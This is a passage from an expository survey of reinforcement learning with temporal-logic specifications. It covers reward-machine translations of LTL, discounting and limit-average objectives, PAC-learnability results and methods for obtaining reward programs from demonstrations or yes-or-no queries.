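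Errors can still arise from runs that visit accepting states many times before they fail. Take the task of never breaking a decoration, for which every step counts as accepting until something breaks. A careless policy that breaks something with probability 0.001 per step is sure to fail eventually, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0. Another policy has a 10% chance of breaking something on its first step and is safe afterwards, so it satisfies the specification with probability 0.9. Under eventual discounting with γ = 0.99, and with returns multiplied by 1 − γ to put them on the same scale, the careless policy gets 0.91 and the other 0.90. The learner therefore prefers the policy that is sure to fail. Raising γ to 0.995 puts the two in the right order, but a careless policy that breaks something with probability 0.0001 per step would still rank above the safer one.

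Voloshin and colleagues prove a bound on such errors. The satisfaction probability of the policy that eventual discounting selects falls short of the best possible by at most

2 × ln(1/γ) × (average number of accepting visits on failing runs),

where the average is for whichever policy makes it largest. If that average is 10, the loss is at most 0.20 for γ = 0.99 and 0.02 for γ = 0.999. If it is 1,000, the bound for γ = 0.99 is about 20, which is no use for a probability. The average depends on the environment, so the designer again can't know in advance which γ is high enough. The paper's introduction promises a policy that maximises the probability of satisfaction, which is more than this bound guarantees.

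Learning is also less reliable without discounting between visits. Bozkurt and colleagues note that Q-learning can then settle on wrong values. Suppose a robot wanders in a closed corridor where it never earns any reward, and its table starts with a value of 1 for every square. Each update moves an entry towards the value of the next square, which is also 1, so the entries stay at 1 when they should be 0.

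### Changing the source language

Another way to make the translation correct is to change what the specification means. *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) uses a version of LTL in which later events count for less. In the simplest case, a run that reaches its goal after k steps scores γᵏ instead of 1. If all of a formula's operators use the same discount factor, the formula translates into a finite reward machine for discounted rewards. Small changes in the transition probabilities then cause only small changes in a policy's value, which also makes it easier to learn from specifications in this language.

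In the waiting example with γ = 0.99 and a lift that comes once in a thousand steps, discounted LTL gives the stairs a score of about 0.50 and the lift 0.09. The robot should therefore take the stairs. This is no longer a mistranslation, because the specification itself now ranks a quick route that may fail above a slow one that is certain to work. That may be closer than plain "eventually" to what somebody means when they want a coffee this morning. But if the user wants the robot never to enter a certain room, discounting makes an intrusion next year matter less than one today. As with GLTL's expiry rate, the user has to choose the discount factor, and it has no obvious right value.

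### Limit averages and their limits

A limit-average reward is unaffected by delay, so it looks like a better target for tasks without a deadline. For "eventually s₁", Alur and colleagues use a two-state reward machine that gives a reward of 0 per step until the robot reaches s₁ and 1 per step forever after. A run's long-run average is 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so a policy's value is its probability of success. Swapping the 0 and the 1 gives a correct machine for "never s₁". Both machines depend only on labels, so they work unchanged in every building.

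For □◇c, which requires returning to the charger infinitely often, no finite machine that reads only labels is correct in every environment. The simplest candidate gives a reward of 1 for each step at the charger. A patrol that returns every 1,000 steps then averages 0.001, while a robot with a 99% chance of parking at the charger for good and a 1% chance of falling down a shaft averages 0.99, even though the patrol is certain to satisfy the specification and the robot is not. A machine with more states could keep giving reward for 1,000 steps after each visit, but a patrol in a larger building may need a million steps per round. Alur and colleagues prove that every finite machine fails in this way, because a long enough stretch without the charger makes it repeat a loop of states whose average reward must be lower than that of constant charging.

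A correct translation exists if the reward machine may depend on the environment's states and actions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proved this, answering a question that earlier work had left open. The proof covers all omega-regular objectives, which are the sets of acceptable infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. These include everything that LTL can express.

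### Why the reward needs memory

Le and colleagues first show that a plain reward function isn't enough, using a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The car can idle where it is or drive to the station and back. If it refuels once and then idles forever, its long-run average reward is the same as if it had never refuelled, because a single trip doesn't affect the limit. So if refuelling once is optimal for the reward, never refuelling is too, even though it fails the task. Knowing the transition probabilities wouldn't help, because they are all 1 in this example.

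A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one visit, solves the problem. It gives a reward of 1 per step in the one-visit state and 0 in the other two.

### Building the machine

For the general construction, suppose at first that the translator knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Le and colleagues turn the formula into an automaton, combine it with the environment, and look for end components. An end component is a set of states, with a choice of permitted actions in each, that lets the agent stay in the set forever and reach any of its states from any other. With probability 1, a run eventually stays in one end component and visits each of its states infinitely often. Whether the run satisfies the formula depends only on which automaton states appear in that end component, so each end component is either accepting or not.

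A reward of 1 per step in every state that belongs to an accepting end component can reward behavior that violates the specification. Suppose a robot's task is to visit a charger infinitely often. It can idle in a hall or walk to the charger in the next room, from which it always returns to the hall. The hall and the charger room together form an accepting end component, so the robot would collect 1 per step even if it idled in the hall forever.

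The construction therefore selects smaller accepting components with exactly one permitted action in each state. In the hall, that action is to walk to the charger. The machine gives a reward of 1 per step inside a selected component, but if the robot ever takes a different action there, the reward is 0 from then on. A robot that idles once and then patrols forever therefore averages 0, even though it satisfies the specification. The correctness condition allows this because other policies that satisfy the specification still get the full reward.

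The proof has two halves:

- A run has a long-run average of 1 only if it stays in an accepting component, in which case it satisfies the formula with probability 1. No policy's average reward can therefore exceed its probability of satisfying the formula.
- Any policy can be changed so that it follows the permitted actions once it reaches a selected component. Its average reward is then at least as high as the original policy's probability of satisfying the formula.

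Together, these mean that the highest possible average reward equals the highest possible probability of satisfaction, and that any policy achieving the first also achieves the second. They also imply that a policy within 0.05 of the highest average reward is within 0.05 of the highest satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues had proved that no reduction to discounted rewards that takes at most one real step per simulated step can give a comparable guarantee for "always" specifications. The two results are compatible because limit averages, like LTL, can change abruptly when a probability changes slightly, whereas discounted returns can't.

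### When the map is unknown

A learner usually doesn't know which transitions are possible. In the full version of the construction, the reward machine keeps a list of every transition seen so far and computes the accepting components from it. A wrong action inside a component stops the rewards, but they can resume when the learner discovers a transition not on the list.

Suppose each trip between the hall and the charger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of dropping the robot into a cellar with no way out, but the robot has made fifty trips without falling. The machine therefore treats the circuit as an accepting component and gives a reward of 1 per step. If the robot keeps to the circuit, it will eventually fall. The machine then records the fall and stops giving rewards. The earlier rewards don't matter, because they cover only a finite part of an infinite run.

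The full machine has a separate state for every possible list. For an office with 100 squares, four actions and an automaton with four states, each list has a yes-or-no entry for each of 100 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 160,000 conceivable transitions. One list fits in 20 kilobytes, but there are up to 2 to the power 160,000 possible lists, so no learner could keep a table with an entry for each state. If the translator knows which transitions are possible, for example from a floor plan, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

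### A reward compiled for one building

Le and colleagues' result is consistent with the proof that no label-reading machine works for □◇c, because their machine reads the actual states and actions. It can reward the patrol for every step of its round, however far from the charger, since it can identify the squares that make up the round. But this ties the reward to one environment's state space. The full version of the machine is still correct if the floor becomes more slippery or a door no longer opens, but the translator has to be run again if the robot moves to a building with different squares.

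This is familiar from programming, where source code is portable but the compiled program runs on only one type of processor. It also partly meets Littman and colleagues' demand for task descriptions that work in every environment, since the formula □◇c works in all of them, though the compiled reward does not.

### Learning from the translated reward

A correct reward is useful only if some algorithm can learn from it. Most algorithms for average rewards need a communicating environment, one in which every state is reachable from every other under some policy. Reward machines often break this condition. For example, after the car's first visit to the petrol station, the machine can never return to its "no visits" state.

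Le and colleagues therefore solve a series of discounted problems instead. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted probability of failure is 1/k². For a fixed environment, the discount factor is high enough once it passes some threshold, which is unknown but is eventually passed. The failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every policy is optimal, although the learner never finds out whether it has reached that round. The method avoids the impossibility theorem for discounted rewards because the theorem applies only to a discount factor fixed in advance.

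Kazemi and colleagues keep the environment communicating but cover fewer tasks. They consider absolute liveness specifications, which a run continues to satisfy no matter what finite stretch is added at its beginning. "Return to the charger forever" is one, but "never break a decoration" isn't. For these specifications they construct reward machines that preserve the communicating condition, so an average-reward algorithm can learn in a single unbroken run, without the robot being returned to its starting point. They prove that the method converges, and in their experiments it reliably found optimal policies in this setting, even where earlier methods failed. The user can also add an ordinary reward, such as energy saved, to choose among the policies that satisfy the specification.

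Weakening any LTL formula φ to "eventually φ" turns it into an absolute liveness specification, but this can change the task considerably. For example, "never break a decoration" becomes "from some moment on, never break a decoration", which a robot can satisfy even after breaking many decorations.

*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that learns the task "eventually reach the goal" without a reward. The algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and computes upper and lower bounds on the chance of success. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ. This assumption is wrong at first but correct from some stage on, and with probability 1 the algorithm eventually produces only optimal policies. The method also applies to LTL, because omega-regular tasks reduce to reaching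 a set of states from which success is certain.

The 2024 theorem of Le and colleagues also states that all policies are optimal from some round on, although Palasamudram and colleagues say it proved only that the policies' values converge, and present their own guarantee as stronger. The newer work's advantages are that it has been implemented and that it relates the decisive stage to properties of the environment, mainly the smallest transition probability and the gap between the best policy and the runner-up. With five states, two actions and probabilities in multiples of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum for that gap is about 10⁻²⁹, which the algorithm's error tolerance reaches only around stage 97. On nine standard benchmarks, however, the quality of the learned policies settled at a median of stage 2.

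All these guarantees are for environments with finitely many states and actions. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), which gives a more general scheme of rewards and discounts for LTL, describes guarantees for continuous states and actions as an open problem. Most physical robots have continuous states and actions, as do the simulated arms and runners on which researchers have tested many of these languages.

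## How much expressive power can a learner afford?

An algorithm whose policies are all optimal from some unknown round onwards is awkward to use, because the user never finds out whether that round has passed. Someone who wants to put the coffee robot to work needs to know how long to train it and how good the learned policy will be.

In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, the user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples from any environment, the algorithm must output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. An objective is PAC-learnable if the user can bound N in advance from ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The bound cannot depend on the transition probabilities, which are unknown before training. Some definitions also require N to grow only polynomially.

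### Why discounted rewards are learnable

Discounted return is PAC-learnable because of the simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 1998. As Littman and colleagues informally state it, for every ε there is a tolerance ε′ such that the best policy for any model within ε′ of the real environment performs within ε of the best policy in that environment.

To see where this comes from, run one policy in the real environment and in the model side by side. Let η be the largest probability with which the two can disagree on a single step. After t steps, the two runs have parted company with probability at most tη. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference in average return is therefore at most

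η(1 + 2γ + 3γ² + …) = η/(1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.99 and η at one in a million, this is 0.01, while the highest possible return is 100. The best policy in the model can lose at most 0.02 in reality. So transitions too rare to appear in the samples have little effect on the return.

### Two buildings with swapped buttons

Most LTL objectives are not PAC-learnable. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. An objective is finitary if a fixed number of initial steps determines whether a run satisfies it. "Deliver the coffee within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually deliver the coffee" and "never break a decoration" are not.

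The proof uses a pair of mirrored environments, which can be pictured as two buildings. In each, a robot starts in a lobby with two buttons and must eventually reach the office. In building 1, button 1 takes the robot to the office with probability p, and button 2 takes it to a cellar with no way out, also with probability p. Otherwise nothing happens and the robot can press again. Building 2 is the same with the buttons swapped. A robot that keeps pressing the correct button reaches the office with probability 1, however small p is, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never reaches it.

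Under any policy, the robot's success probabilities in the two buildings add up to 1, because every press that leads to the office in one building leads to the cellar in the other. So no policy can be within, say, 0.1 of the best in both. The learner has to find out which building it is in, but the two buildings produce identical data until a press moves the robot.

The probability that at least one of N presses moves the robot is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p of one in a million and N = 100,000, this is about 9.5%. In the other 90.5% of cases the learner can only guess, so in at least one of the buildings its guess is right at most half the time. Its chance of ending up with a good policy in that building is at most 0.095 + 0.905/2, or about 55%.

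More samples would help for this p, but the learner doesn't know p, and p can always be smaller. Yang and colleagues put the minimum number of samples at

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001, so no single N is enough for every p. The proof also applies to learners that can place the robot in any state and try any action there, which is more than reinforcement learning normally allows.

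The same buildings are not a problem when rewards are discounted. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the office, with γ = 0.99. If p is one in a million, the right button has a return of about 0.0001 and the wrong one has a return of 0, so a wrong guess barely lowers the return.

### From one formula to all the others

Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of "always" specifications. A result about a whole class requires only one unlearnable formula in it. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula is unlearnable by itself, which makes it possible to draw the exact boundary between learnable and unlearnable formulas.

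A formula is finitary if, on every run, finitely many steps are enough to confirm success or failure. Any other formula has an infinite run on which no finite number of steps is enough. For example, a run in which nothing breaks satisfies "never break a decoration", but after any number of steps a decoration could still break. The formula "eventually reach the office" has the same problem on a run that never reaches the office, which fails even though the agent could still have arrived after any number of steps.

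Given such a run, Yang and colleagues relabel the two buildings. Waiting in the lobby replays the open-ended run, one exit continues it, and the other leads to the event that reverses whether the formula is satisfied. For "never break a decoration", nothing is broken in the lobby or the office, and the cellar contains a broken vase. A run then satisfies the formula exactly when it reaches the office, so the earlier lower bound on N still applies.

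To prove the converse, they turn a finitary formula into a finite automaton, give a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts, and solve the product MDP with an existing algorithm that has a PAC guarantee for runs of fixed length.

### Fifteen algorithms in the lobby

Yang and colleagues also tested whether existing methods need more samples as p falls. They combined five ways of turning LTL into rewards, including Bozkurt and colleagues' method with two discount factors, with three learning algorithms, and tuned the settings so that all 15 combinations could converge within about 100,000 steps. In the two-button environment, they varied p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and the number of samples from 10 to 100,000. They repeated each experiment until they could precisely estimate the chance of learning a policy within 0.1 of the best.

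For each p, that chance rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples grew, and the rise came later for smaller p. The paper describes the number of samples needed for a 90% chance as growing exponentially, but p fell by a constant factor from one setting to the next, so growth in proportion to 1/p would also look exponential. Results were similar on a grid where the robot's moves often failed. Every method worked once it had enough data, but a user who knows only the number of samples can't tell which curve applies, and so can't tell whether the policy is good.

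### "Always", and an operator that expires

The formula □g, "always g", is fragile in the same way, even with no choice of buttons. Suppose the robot is in a good state and leaves it with probability ε at each step. It satisfies the formula with probability 1 if ε is 0, but with probability 0 if ε is one in a billion, because it eventually leaves. Littman and colleagues consider two actions, each with its own chance of leaving. When that chance is zero for one and tiny for the other, only the first is near-optimal, and no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to tell them apart. An almost perfect model can therefore lead to the worst possible policy, so LTL has no simulation lemma.

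In GLTL, the variant of LTL whose operators expire at random, the jump disappears. If μ is the probability that "always" expires at each step, the robot's probability of success is, as in the earlier example with decorations,

V = μ / (μ + (1 − μ)ε).

Littman and colleagues print a slightly different expression. Their diagram uses a symbol for the chance of staying, but in the expression that symbol has to mean the chance of leaving.

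| Chance of leaving per step | LTL | GLTL, μ = 0.1 | GLTL, μ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.09 |

V is steepest at ε = 0, where its slope is −(1 − μ)/μ. With μ = 0.1, an error of 0.001 in the estimate of ε changes V by at most 0.009. With μ = 0.001, the same error can change V by 0.5. So the learner has to know the environment more precisely as the operator gets closer to a real "always".

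Discounting has the same effect, and here it gives the same formula. A reward of 1 for every step in the good state has an average return of 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). Multiplying by 1 − γ rescales this to between 0 and 1, and substituting μ for 1 − γ then gives V.

### A general test

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) show in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that any objective that assigns a bounded score to each infinite run is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that agree on their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

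Discounted return meets the condition because rewards after step H add at most γᴴ/(1 − γ) when no reward exceeds 1. "Eventually reach the office" fails because two runs can agree for a million steps before only one arrives. LTL scores are always 0 or 1, so with ε = ½ the condition requires that runs with the same first H steps have the same score. That is the definition of a finitary formula, so the LTL formulas that meet the condition are exactly those that are learnable according to the 2021 theorem.

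The proof cuts every run off after H steps and fills in the rest with an arbitrary fixed continuation. If H is large enough, this changes no score by more than ε/3. A policy within ε/3 of the best for the shortened problem is then within ε of the best for the original, and algorithms with PAC guarantees for runs of fixed length already exist. (The paper counts two errors of this size where there are three, but a larger H repairs that.)

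A second version of the theorem covers computable objectives. An objective is computable if a program can read a run step by step and print its score to any requested precision in finite time. The program reads only finitely many steps before printing, so nothing later in the run can change the score by more than the requested precision. Computable objectives are therefore uniformly continuous. A computer can also find a suitable H by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until the program can score every sequence of that length without reading further.

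For a reward machine with discounted rewards, the scoring program runs the machine for H steps and adds up the rewards. Setting H to 917 is enough for an error of 0.01 when γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1.

The test also applies to the translation by Bozkurt and colleagues, which uses one discount factor in accepting states and another, closer to 1, elsewhere. With their values of 0.99 and 0.99999, rewards after H steps add at most 0.99999ᴴ to the score, which falls below 0.01 after about 460,000 steps. The translated objective is therefore PAC-learnable for any fixed pair of discount factors, as Yang and colleagues conjectured in 2021. But the guarantee covers only the discounted score, so if 0.99999 is too low for the environment, the learner may reliably find a policy that does poorly on the formula. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* makes a related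 criticism of earlier LTL methods, that it is unclear in practice how to choose the settings their optimality depends on.

GLTL also passes, because later events stop mattering once all of a formula's operators have expired at the same step. The paper's bound on H increases quickly as formulas grow. With μ = 0.1 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 44 steps for one operator and about 4,600 for three.

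The test puts no limit on memory. A monitor with unlimited counters, like the RML program that matches loaded cups with unloaded ones, yields a uniformly continuous objective if its rewards are bounded and discounted. Sample requirements therefore don't limit how much memory a language can use. A language becomes unlearnable when events arbitrarily far in the future can still change the score by a fixed amount.

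Uniform continuity is sufficient but not necessary for an objective to be learnable. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that scores 0 for the single sequence abaabaaab…, in which the blocks of a's keep getting longer, and 1 for every other sequence. This objective is discontinuous at that sequence but trivial to learn. They state that every policy scores 1, but a policy with unlimited memory could produce the sequence and score 0. The example still works because every policy without memory scores 1.

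### What assumptions can buy

The impossibility theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every environment, so knowledge about the environment can make learning possible again. Three kinds of knowledge or restriction appear in this literature.

**A limit on the length of runs.** A deadline makes any formula finitary. SPECTRL's specifications are finitary when the user fixes the number of steps. But the guarantee can be almost useless. With a deadline of 100 steps and p at one in a million, even pressing the right button gets the robot to the office only about once in 10,000 attempts. Every policy is then within 0.0001 of the best, including one that keeps pressing the wrong button, so the guarantee doesn't help a user who is willing to let the robot press for a month.

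**A known minimum probability.** Suppose the learner knows that every transition that can happen at all has a probability of at least p. If it tries an action n times and the robot never leaves a region, the chance that it has missed an exit is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. To push this below δ, it needs

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

trials, or 688 for p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001. Palasamudram and colleagues use this rule to decide when a run is stuck. It also removes the difficulty with "always g", since the learner can now establish that an exit doesn't exist. Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues gave a PAC algorithm under this assumption in 2014, and Pranav Ashok and colleagues another in 2019. The number of samples now depends on p, and at one in a million the rule asks for 6.9 million trials of the action.

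**A known time scale.** In 2014 Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu obtained a PAC guarantee that depends on how long the environment takes to settle into its long-run behaviour. Palasamudram and colleagues list later results that use a mixing time or an expected distance instead. In the lobby, the robot waits 1/p presses on average before anything happens. If this average is at most 1,000 presses, p is at least 0.001, so in this example knowing an upper bound on the wait is equivalent to knowing a lower bound on p.

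A designer can know the minimum transition probability when the randomness was programmed, as in a network protocol that retries with probability ½, but not when it comes from something like a slippery office floor. If the designer guesses a minimum that is too high, the resulting guarantee may be false, and the data won't reveal the error.

### Guarantees without a date

The alternative is to keep the full range of environments and accept a weaker guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues runs for as long as the user allows, then returns a policy and the best error bound it can establish. That bound may be 1, which gives no information about a probability.

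Learning in the limit requires only that the values of successive policies converge to the best value with probability 1. A learner can meet this requirement in either building. As long as p is above zero, some press eventually moves the robot, and from then on the learner can identify the right button, although the time this takes can't be predicted beforehand.

The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues, which assumes a smaller minimum probability at each stage, has a guarantee of this sort for reaching a goal in any finite environment. The learner needs to know the states and actions but not the probabilities. In an experiment on a benchmark about philosophers sharing forks, the policy's success rate settled at stage 2, but the computed upper and lower bounds on the best success rate began to converge only around stage 16. A user who waited for the bounds to converge would have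 trained for many more stages than necessary.

Chang and Bansal (2026) prove in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* that a much simpler learner, Quasar, converges. Quasar is Q-learning without discounting, with values fixed at 1 for goal states and 0 for other terminal states. The proof assumes that the agent eventually reaches a terminal state whatever it does. It also needs the usual conditions that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and reduces its step sizes at a suitable rate.

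Without a discount factor, the standard proof for Q-learning fails because an update no longer shrinks the largest error in the table. Chang and Bansal weight each error by the expected time until the run ends. If that time is at most 100 steps from every state under every policy, an exact update shrinks the weighted error by at least 1%, as a discount factor of 0.99 would, even if the learner doesn't know the 100-step bound.

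The assumption holds in the lobby, where every button eventually takes the robot to a final state. It fails on an ordinary office floor, where the robot can move back and forth between two squares for ever. Chang and Bansal point out that collapsing each such region into a single state reduces any environment to the permitted form. But the learner would first have to discover those regions, which requires knowing which transitions are possible, and Quasar does not store this. On standard benchmarks, a version of Quasar that replays each episode backwards found the best value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the earlier method that builds a model.

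A regret guarantee limits the total shortfall during training, usually by requiring that the average shortfall per episode go to zero. Majumdar and colleagues gave an algorithm with a regret guarantee for LTL in 2025. Palasamudram and colleagues object that such a guarantee permits infinitely many suboptimal policies. For example, a learner that fails in every episode whose number is a perfect square fails 100 times in its first 10,000 episodes, a rate of 1%. The rate keeps falling as training continues, even though the learner never stops failing. This may be acceptable for a robot that earns money, but it is less so if each failure destroys the robot.

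Bayesian methods solve the problem on average over the environments the designer considers plausible, rather than in every environment. If the designer of the lobby robot regards all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the average chance that N presses reveal nothing is 1/(N + 1), or 1% after 99 presses. But in a building where p is one in a million, 99 presses reveal nothing 99.99% of the time.

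*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) applies this approach to LTL. The agent keeps a belief about the transition probabilities, which for finite environments amounts to a count of how often it has seen each transition. To choose an action, it samples possible environments from the belief and searches through sequences of future actions while tracking the formula's automaton. It abandons a branch as soon as the automaton can no longer accept. The search includes future changes in the belief, so an action can be worthwhile for what it would reveal.

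The ideal policy for such an agent performs best on average given its belief, but computing it exactly is usually intractable, so the search only approximates it. In Hau and Abate's experiments, the method satisfied specifications more often and with fewer samples than methods that learn no model. The agent could also use its model to avoid some violations during training. A PAC guarantee covers only the final policy, so a learner can meet it and still break vases until training ends.

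### Samples are not the only cost

The 2021 theorem bounds the number of samples but not the computing time. Its definition also allows the bound on N to include a constant that depends on the formula. For a finitary formula, that constant can be very large, because the automaton's size can be doubly exponential in the formula's length and the bound grows with the square of the number of states.

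The bound is very large even for a small automaton. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it is about 4 × 10¹⁵ steps for an office of 100 squares with four automaton states, four actions, a deadline of 100 steps, and ε and δ both set to 0.05. The QR-Max algorithm of Trapasso and colleagues found an optimal policy in about 24,000 steps for an office task of similar size, though without a deadline. PAC bounds of this type are useful for distinguishing learnable problems from unlearnable ones, but much less useful for planning a training run.

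The length of a specification is a poor predictor of the size of its automaton. The LTL formula for "a holds for 100 steps" is a conjunction of 100 terms, and its automaton needs only about 100 states to count the steps, while some short formulas have huge automata. Hau and Abate use limit-deterministic automata, which confine their non-deterministic choices to an initial part, because fully deterministic automata generally lead to a larger product MDP. Their algorithm also creates product states only when it reaches them.

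The general proof from 2023 is even more wasteful, because it treats every possible history as a separate state. With 100 squares, four actions and only ten steps, that already gives about 10²⁶ states. A reward machine avoids this because its four states summarise everything about the history that matters to the office task, so the product has 400 states. Finite memory therefore makes the computation feasible, although learning from a bounded number of samples is possible without it.

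Learners also differ in how much memory they need. For a product with 400 states and four actions, Quasar stores 1,600 values and 1,600 counters, whereas a full table of transition estimates has 640,000 entries.

The table compares the main languages. "PAC" refers to the number of samples, in finite environments with unknown probabilities.

| Language | What it can express | Translation into rewards | Learning guarantee |
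|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted Markov reward | Sums of rewards for single transitions | None needed | PAC |
| Discounted reward machine | The same, with finite memory | Exact, through the product MDP | PAC |
| Discounted rewards from a monitor with counters, such as RML | The same, with unlimited memory | Exact, but the product can be infinite | PAC if rewards are bounded; the proof for tabular Q-learning no longer applies |
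| LTL or SPECTRL with a fixed deadline | Whatever a fixed number of steps can settle | Exact, with the reward at the deadline | PAC |
| GLTL | Temporal tasks whose operators expire at random | A reward machine with random transitions | PAC |
| Discounted LTL with one discount factor | Temporal tasks in which later events count for less | A finite reward machine | PAC |
| "Eventually" and "always" | Reaching or avoiding something, with no deadline | No discounted reward is correct everywhere; a two-state limit-average machine is | Not PAC without assumptions; optimal in the limit |
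| Full LTL and omega-regular objectives | Also tasks that recur for ever | A limit-average machine that reads the environment's states | Not PAC without assumptions, except for finitary formulas; optimal in the limit |
| Limit-average reward machine | Long-run averages, with finite memory | Exact, through the product MDP | PAC only under assumptions such as a known mixing time; optimal in the limit |

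## Can the reward program be written automatically?

With every language described so far, a person has to write the reward program, which requires knowing the language, and may still get it wrong. More than half of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study failed even though they had only four numbers to set. Researchers have therefore tried to obtain reward programs from recordings of an expert at work, from a person's yes-or-no answers, and from language models that read a description in English. These sources automate different parts of the job and differ in what people can check the finished program against.

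### Filling in the numbers from examples

An engineer often knows which events matter in a task but not how much reward each one deserves. Zhou and Li (2021), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, let the engineer write a sketch, which is a program with holes where the numbers should go. One of their tasks is DoorKey, a small grid world in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal tile. Normally only the goal gives a reward. Slightly simplified, the sketch is:

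```
reach the goal   -> ?1
unlock the door  -> ?2
close the door   -> ?3, or 0 once these penalties would exceed ?2
pick up the key  -> ?4, or 0 after unlocking the door
drop the key     -> ?5, or 0 after unlocking the door
```

Some ways of filling the holes would be mistakes. If picking up the key earns 1 and dropping it costs 0.5, the agent can gain 0.5 again and again by doing both, much as the virtual dog gained from walking in a loop. If closing the door costs too much, a half-trained agent may learn to stay away from the door for good. The engineer therefore adds constraints:

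- ?1 is the largest of the five numbers and ?2 is the next largest.
- ?4 + ?5 is at most 0, so picking up and dropping the key brings no net gain before discounting.
- ?3 is at most 0, but ?2 + ?3 is at least 0, which keeps the penalty for closing the door mild. (The paper prints this inequality the other way round, which contradicts its own explanation.)

The numbers 10, 3, −1, 1 and −1 satisfy all of these. With them, the agent loses 1 each of the first three times it closes the door and nothing after that.

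The algorithm then uses an expert's demonstrations to choose among the permitted numbers, so nobody has to specify a reward for each step of a demonstration. Zhou and Li assume that some way of filling the holes gives a reward under which the expert acts well, and their algorithm searches for those numbers. It trains an agent on its current best guess, and trains a neural network to tell the agent's runs from the expert's. It then shifts the numbers towards values that make the two kinds of run harder to tell apart, and repeats.

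With ten demonstrations on an 8 × 8 grid, agents learned DoorKey in fewer steps than with the goal-only reward, while two standard methods of learning from demonstrations made almost no progress. One demonstration worked as well as ten. The finished program also sped up learning on a 16 × 16 grid. In a harder maze, where boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors, six demonstrations were enough, but performance fell sharply with fewer.

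The method needs both the constraints and the demonstrations. Without constraints, agents took about as long to learn DoorKey as they did with the goal-only reward. In another maze, Zhou and Li filled the holes with random numbers that met every constraint instead of using demonstrations, and agents learned more slowly than with the goal-only reward. Demonstrations also can't repair a sketch that leaves out an event. For example, if the engineer leaves vases out of the sketch, no choice of the five numbers will protect them.

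### Asking about runs on which two formulas disagree

Someone who can't write temporal logic may still recognise an acceptable run. For example, the English instruction to the office robot left open whether the robot may break decorations after the delivery. To find out which of the two possible formulas the person means, it is enough to ask whether a run in which the robot does so is acceptable.

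Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm for LTL on finite runs. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the answers so far. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess, picks another, and looks for a run on which the two disagree. The person's answer about that run must contradict one of the two, and the learner deletes every formula that the answer contradicts. If no such run exists, the two are equivalent, and the learner drops the second without asking a question.

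In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point the learner's guess requires only that a delivery come at some time after each pickup. The learner shows the user a run with two pickups and then a delivery, the user rejects it, and the correct formula becomes the new guess. Learning the formula takes 20 answers from the user, or 16 when the user also gives a hint in English that a delivery should follow a pickup.

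Roy and Huang tested the learner five times on each of 36 target formulas, and it found an equivalent formula every time. It needed an average of 16.2 answers when it could construct any sequence of labels, and 12.5 when the runs had to be possible in a particular environment. These averages include an opening batch of up to ten random runs. The largest targets, which had seven symbols like the office robot's formula, needed 20.9 answers on average and 32 at most, with up to 5.1 million candidates on the list. On an office grid, a slightly weaker version of the coffee task, which forbids decorations only on the way to the coffee, needed 18.4 answers on average.

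However, a computer program played the part of the person and never made a mistake. A single wrong answer would permanently delete the right formula. False hints did no harm when the learner used hints only to decide which rival formulas to try first, but they cut its success rate to between 54% and 74% when it used them to narrow the list of candidates. The learner also received a limit on the formula's size, set just above the true size. Raising the limit from eight symbols to nine increased one list of candidates to 31 million formulas.

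Questions about one environment also can't settle what the person wants in another. In a simulated taxi world, the learner can't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver", because every delivery there requires a pickup. Likewise, questions about an office without decorations can't reveal that the person objects to breaking them.

Random tests are a poor substitute for this search. Roy and Huang also tried a version of the learner that compares its guess with only three rival formulas at a time. In the environments, this version asked fewer questions but ended with a wrong formula 135 times. Checking each wrong formula on 60 random runs exposed only three of the errors, because the runs that reveal an error are often ones that random behaviour almost never produces.

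### Language models that write Python

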